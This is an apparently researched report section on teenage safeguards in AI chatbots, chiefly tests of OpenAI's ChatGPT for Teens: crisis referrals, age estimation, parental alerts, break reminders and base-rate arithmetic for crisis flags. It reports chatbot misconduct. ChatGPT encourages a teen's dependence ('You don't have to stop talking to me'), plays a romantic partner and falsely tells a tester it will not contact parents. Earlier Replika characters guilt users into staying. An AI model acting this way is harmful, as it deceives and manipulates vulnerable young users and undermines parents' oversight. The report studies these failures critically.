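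OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added controls. In September 2025 it let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Software flags possible self-harm, and trained reviewers look at the exchange before a parent may receive an alert (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). The next month OpenAI said it was also rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. How much this helps depends on the model that receives them. In the replayed conversations of deluded users, extra reasoning before each reply made little difference.

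OpenAI then introduced age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a group of settings that OpenAI turns on for users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom it estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises break reminders, consistent signs that ChatGPT is AI, and parental alerts about eating disorders as well as self-harm. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings.

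Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those on chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Google, by contrast, opened Gemini to younger children in 2025 through accounts that parents manage. Replika made its best-known changes in 2023, when it removed erotic role-play and added an age gate. Italy's regulator still found the age gate deficient in 2025.

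### The main test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most direct evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. The institute happened to test ChatGPT on teenage accounts just before the launch. It repeated the prompts afterwards, sending more than 4,000 in total, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not explain every difference. The institute did not test voice conversations or calculate how often its scorers agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media has campaigned for stricter chatbot laws while taking money from OpenAI.

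### Notices that the user is talking to AI

Almost every companion law requires some notice that the chatbot is not human. Linnea Laestadius, who led the early study of Replika's forum, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University questioned this requirement in a February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that reminders will probably do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. An earlier case supports them, in which Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA and still wanted to talk with it alone.

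The researchers also argue that reminders could be harmful. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has nobody else may feel worse when she is reminded that it isn't a person. Campos-Castillo adds that one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The researchers expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is less emotional, so a notice at the start may be safer than one at a fixed time.

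The two researchers are making an argument, not reporting an experiment, and they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, according to Michigan State University (2026). Legislators are currently guessing at how often reminders should appear. To test this, a team could adapt the British trial of warm and cold chatbots by randomly assigning adults to reminders every hour, every three hours or not at all, then measuring their distress at parting from the chatbot.

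A chatbot's replies can also weaken the effect of a notice. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects, and most replies were much the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT named a favourite colour. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused romance with a tester who declared a crush, but answered as a partner would when another asked, "Are you cheating on me?" When asked directly, however, it said it had no feelings.

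### Break reminders and time limits

In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute's testers saw two break reminders. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. When testers spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours, they saw none.

ChatGPT therefore seems to measure the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app. A provider that restarts its timer with each new chat could fail to show reminders that Colorado's proposed rules would require.

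The institute recorded whether reminders appeared, but not whether anyone took a break. The main chatbot trials did not measure this either, so no direct evidence supports the three-hour interval in most state laws.

A hard limit is more likely to change behaviour, but only if users can't bypass it. Parents can set Quiet Hours, during which the app shuts down, but testers got around them by changing the device's time zone. The default limits in Adam's Law will fail in the same way if providers rely on the device's clock.

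### Crisis referrals

For the crisis test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for outside help. The table compares ChatGPT's replies on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
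| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is small enough to be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and it was very uneven across topics. The share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, so almost a quarter of those replies named no hotline. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that needed none. Teenagers who see a hotline number that often may stop reading it.

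Clinicians judged much of the content of the replies sound, and ChatGPT refused to help a tester hide an eating disorder from her mother. But replies to the same prompts had become harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. During one conversation about disordered eating, the app prompted the tester to rate it in the App Store.

Companion apps performed far worse than general-purpose chatbots in the Singapore-led test of six products by Liao and colleagues. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for Character.AI and Replika, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those in which the user had a plan. Gemini recognised nearly all the danger in both kinds of conversation, yet its replies drew five or more flags for harm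 in 43% of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and 28% of those involving a plan.

New York's and California's crisis-protocol rules were already in force when the team ran these tests, but the simulated users were Singaporean, so the results cannot show whether the companies broke American law.

Neither test followed users after a referral, and a chatbot can show the 988 number every time without anyone calling it. To find out whether referrals help, researchers would need to know how many users contact 988 and what happens to them. The referral counts that California will collect from 2027 will not include this information.

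### Age estimation

OpenAI predicts age from signals such as the topics a person discusses, the hours they use ChatGPT and how long they have had their account. When it is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teenage settings, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*.

Over seven days, the institute's testers ran about 1,000 prompts on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some testers wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but all the accounts stayed in adult mode.

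A handful of accounts is too few to establish an error rate, and a week may be too short to test a system that relies on users' habits. But even a rare failure matters legally, because Oregon's duties begin when a provider "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and a statement such as "I'm 13" in the chat would be good evidence.

OpenAI's launch announcement contains no error rates. Published figures exist for a different method, estimating age from a face. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs, and the better ones were off by an average of about three years on visa photos. A program with that average error cannot reliably distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

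Age checks can also misclassify adults as minors. If a provider with 100 million adult users made this mistake with 2% of them, 2 million people would have to prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. Providers need to publish how often they mistake adults for minors and minors for adults, because they can reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors also had a weak point in its age checks. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that the company at first judged age partly by the type of character a user chose. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the company announced the ban.

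### Parental controls

The institute tested OpenAI's parental alerts with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, in sessions that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI replied that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it then added this to its help pages. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the company also said that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active, making the findings "inaccurate". Some test accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, which weakens the result. The delay is still a practical danger, because a parent who links accounts on the evening a child seems desperate may wrongly assume that alerts are on.

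Older accounts did produce alerts. Before the launch, one 13-year-old's account triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account triggered two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that, and the linking delay explains part of the pattern. For comparison, the institute says some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

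ChatGPT also told one tester, posing as a 16-year-old with alerts turned on, that it would not contact parents. If ChatGPT regularly says this, a state could add it to a deception claim. The false assurance could also destroy a teenager's trust when an alert arrives.

These controls apply only if a teenager agrees to link accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. Parents cannot read the chats, which protects the teenager's privacy but leaves parents few other ways to notice a problem if an alert is missed.

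Ambrose prefers parental controls to bans and age checks because families differ in what their children need. That is a fair argument for letting parents adjust the settings, but a less persuasive one for relying on parents for crisis protection, since the most isolated teenagers may be the least likely to have a parent's account linked to theirs.

### Why most crisis flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk of suicide in a given week, the share that OpenAI estimates show explicit signs of planning or intent. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector's two rates are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Among a million users, the result would be:

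| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are at risk. The detector wrongly flags a small share of the users who are not at risk, but they outnumber the users who are at risk by 666 to 1. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.135% of the users who are not at risk.

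For a crisis referral, 12% may be good enough. People flagged by mistake spend only a moment reading a hotline number, and some will be unhappy enough to welcome it. A provider should accept many false alarms here to avoid missing more than the 150.

These rates are, however, a good reason to call the police only rarely. Officers would visit more than seven people who were not at risk for each one who was, and such visits can frighten people, expose private conversations and occasionally end in violence. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the same detector would produce over 11 million flags a week. OpenAI has said it may involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress among teenagers, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*.

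An alert to parents falls between the two. Most parents would rather get a false alarm than no alert, but even a correct alert can endanger the child. The 14-year-old in the institute's test lived with an abusive father, and she warned in her messages that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him.

Human review makes the flags more reliable. If reviewers kept 90% of the true cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 1,215 people at risk and about 500 others would remain flagged, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the reviewers would have dismissed the flags for 135 people who needed help. Checking 11 million flags a week at ten minutes each would also take about 47,000 full-time staff.

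A chatbot could make a cheaper second check by asking a question, such as "Are you safe right now?" Before ChatGPT for Teens was introduced, nearly all replies to the psychiatrists' crisis prompts contained a question, and many of these were safety checks. Afterwards, only 13% of replies contained a question. A provider could show a referral at the first sign of risk, ask a follow-up question, and send only specific or repeated danger signs to a reviewer. The reviewer could then decide whether to contact a parent or, if someone is about to act, emergency services.

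### How to withdraw a companion

Some safeguards work by taking the chatbot away, which can itself cause distress. Replika's users grieved in 2023 when their companions changed without warning. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 overnight in August 2025, users attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Character.AI handled its ban on minors' open-ended chats more carefully. It gave almost four weeks' notice, imposed a daily limit in the meantime and let teenagers keep reading their old chats. No trial appears to have compared gradual with sudden withdrawal, so it is unknown how much distress these steps prevented.

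The November 2026 trial of giving up AI suggests that losing access to a chatbot may also benefit some people. But its participants had volunteered and knew they could return, unlike a teenager who permanently loses a character.

The existing evidence suggests a reasonable procedure for ending access to a character. A provider could announce the date several weeks ahead, shorten sessions in stages, and tell users that the decision was the company's, so that they do not think the character rejected them. Characters should not plead or express hurt, since guilt kept some early Replika users from leaving. Users could save their chats and have a last conversation, which many participants in the British trial chose. The provider could also tell heavy users where to find human support before the final day.

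Giving users advance notice leaves a dangerous product running in the meantime. The provider can reduce the danger by immediately blocking sexual role-play with minors, information about suicide methods and encouragement of delusions, while it phases out ordinary conversation. If a user is in acute crisis, the provider should arrange contact with a person before closing the account.

Teenagers may soon lose more access to Character.AI because of its planned sale. Accounts of under-18s will not move to the buyer, so teenagers who still reread old chats could lose them around 31 December. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it linked to support resources and reminded users that they could export their data, according to *An Update on Character.ai*. Its auction announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, contains no advice for these teenagers.
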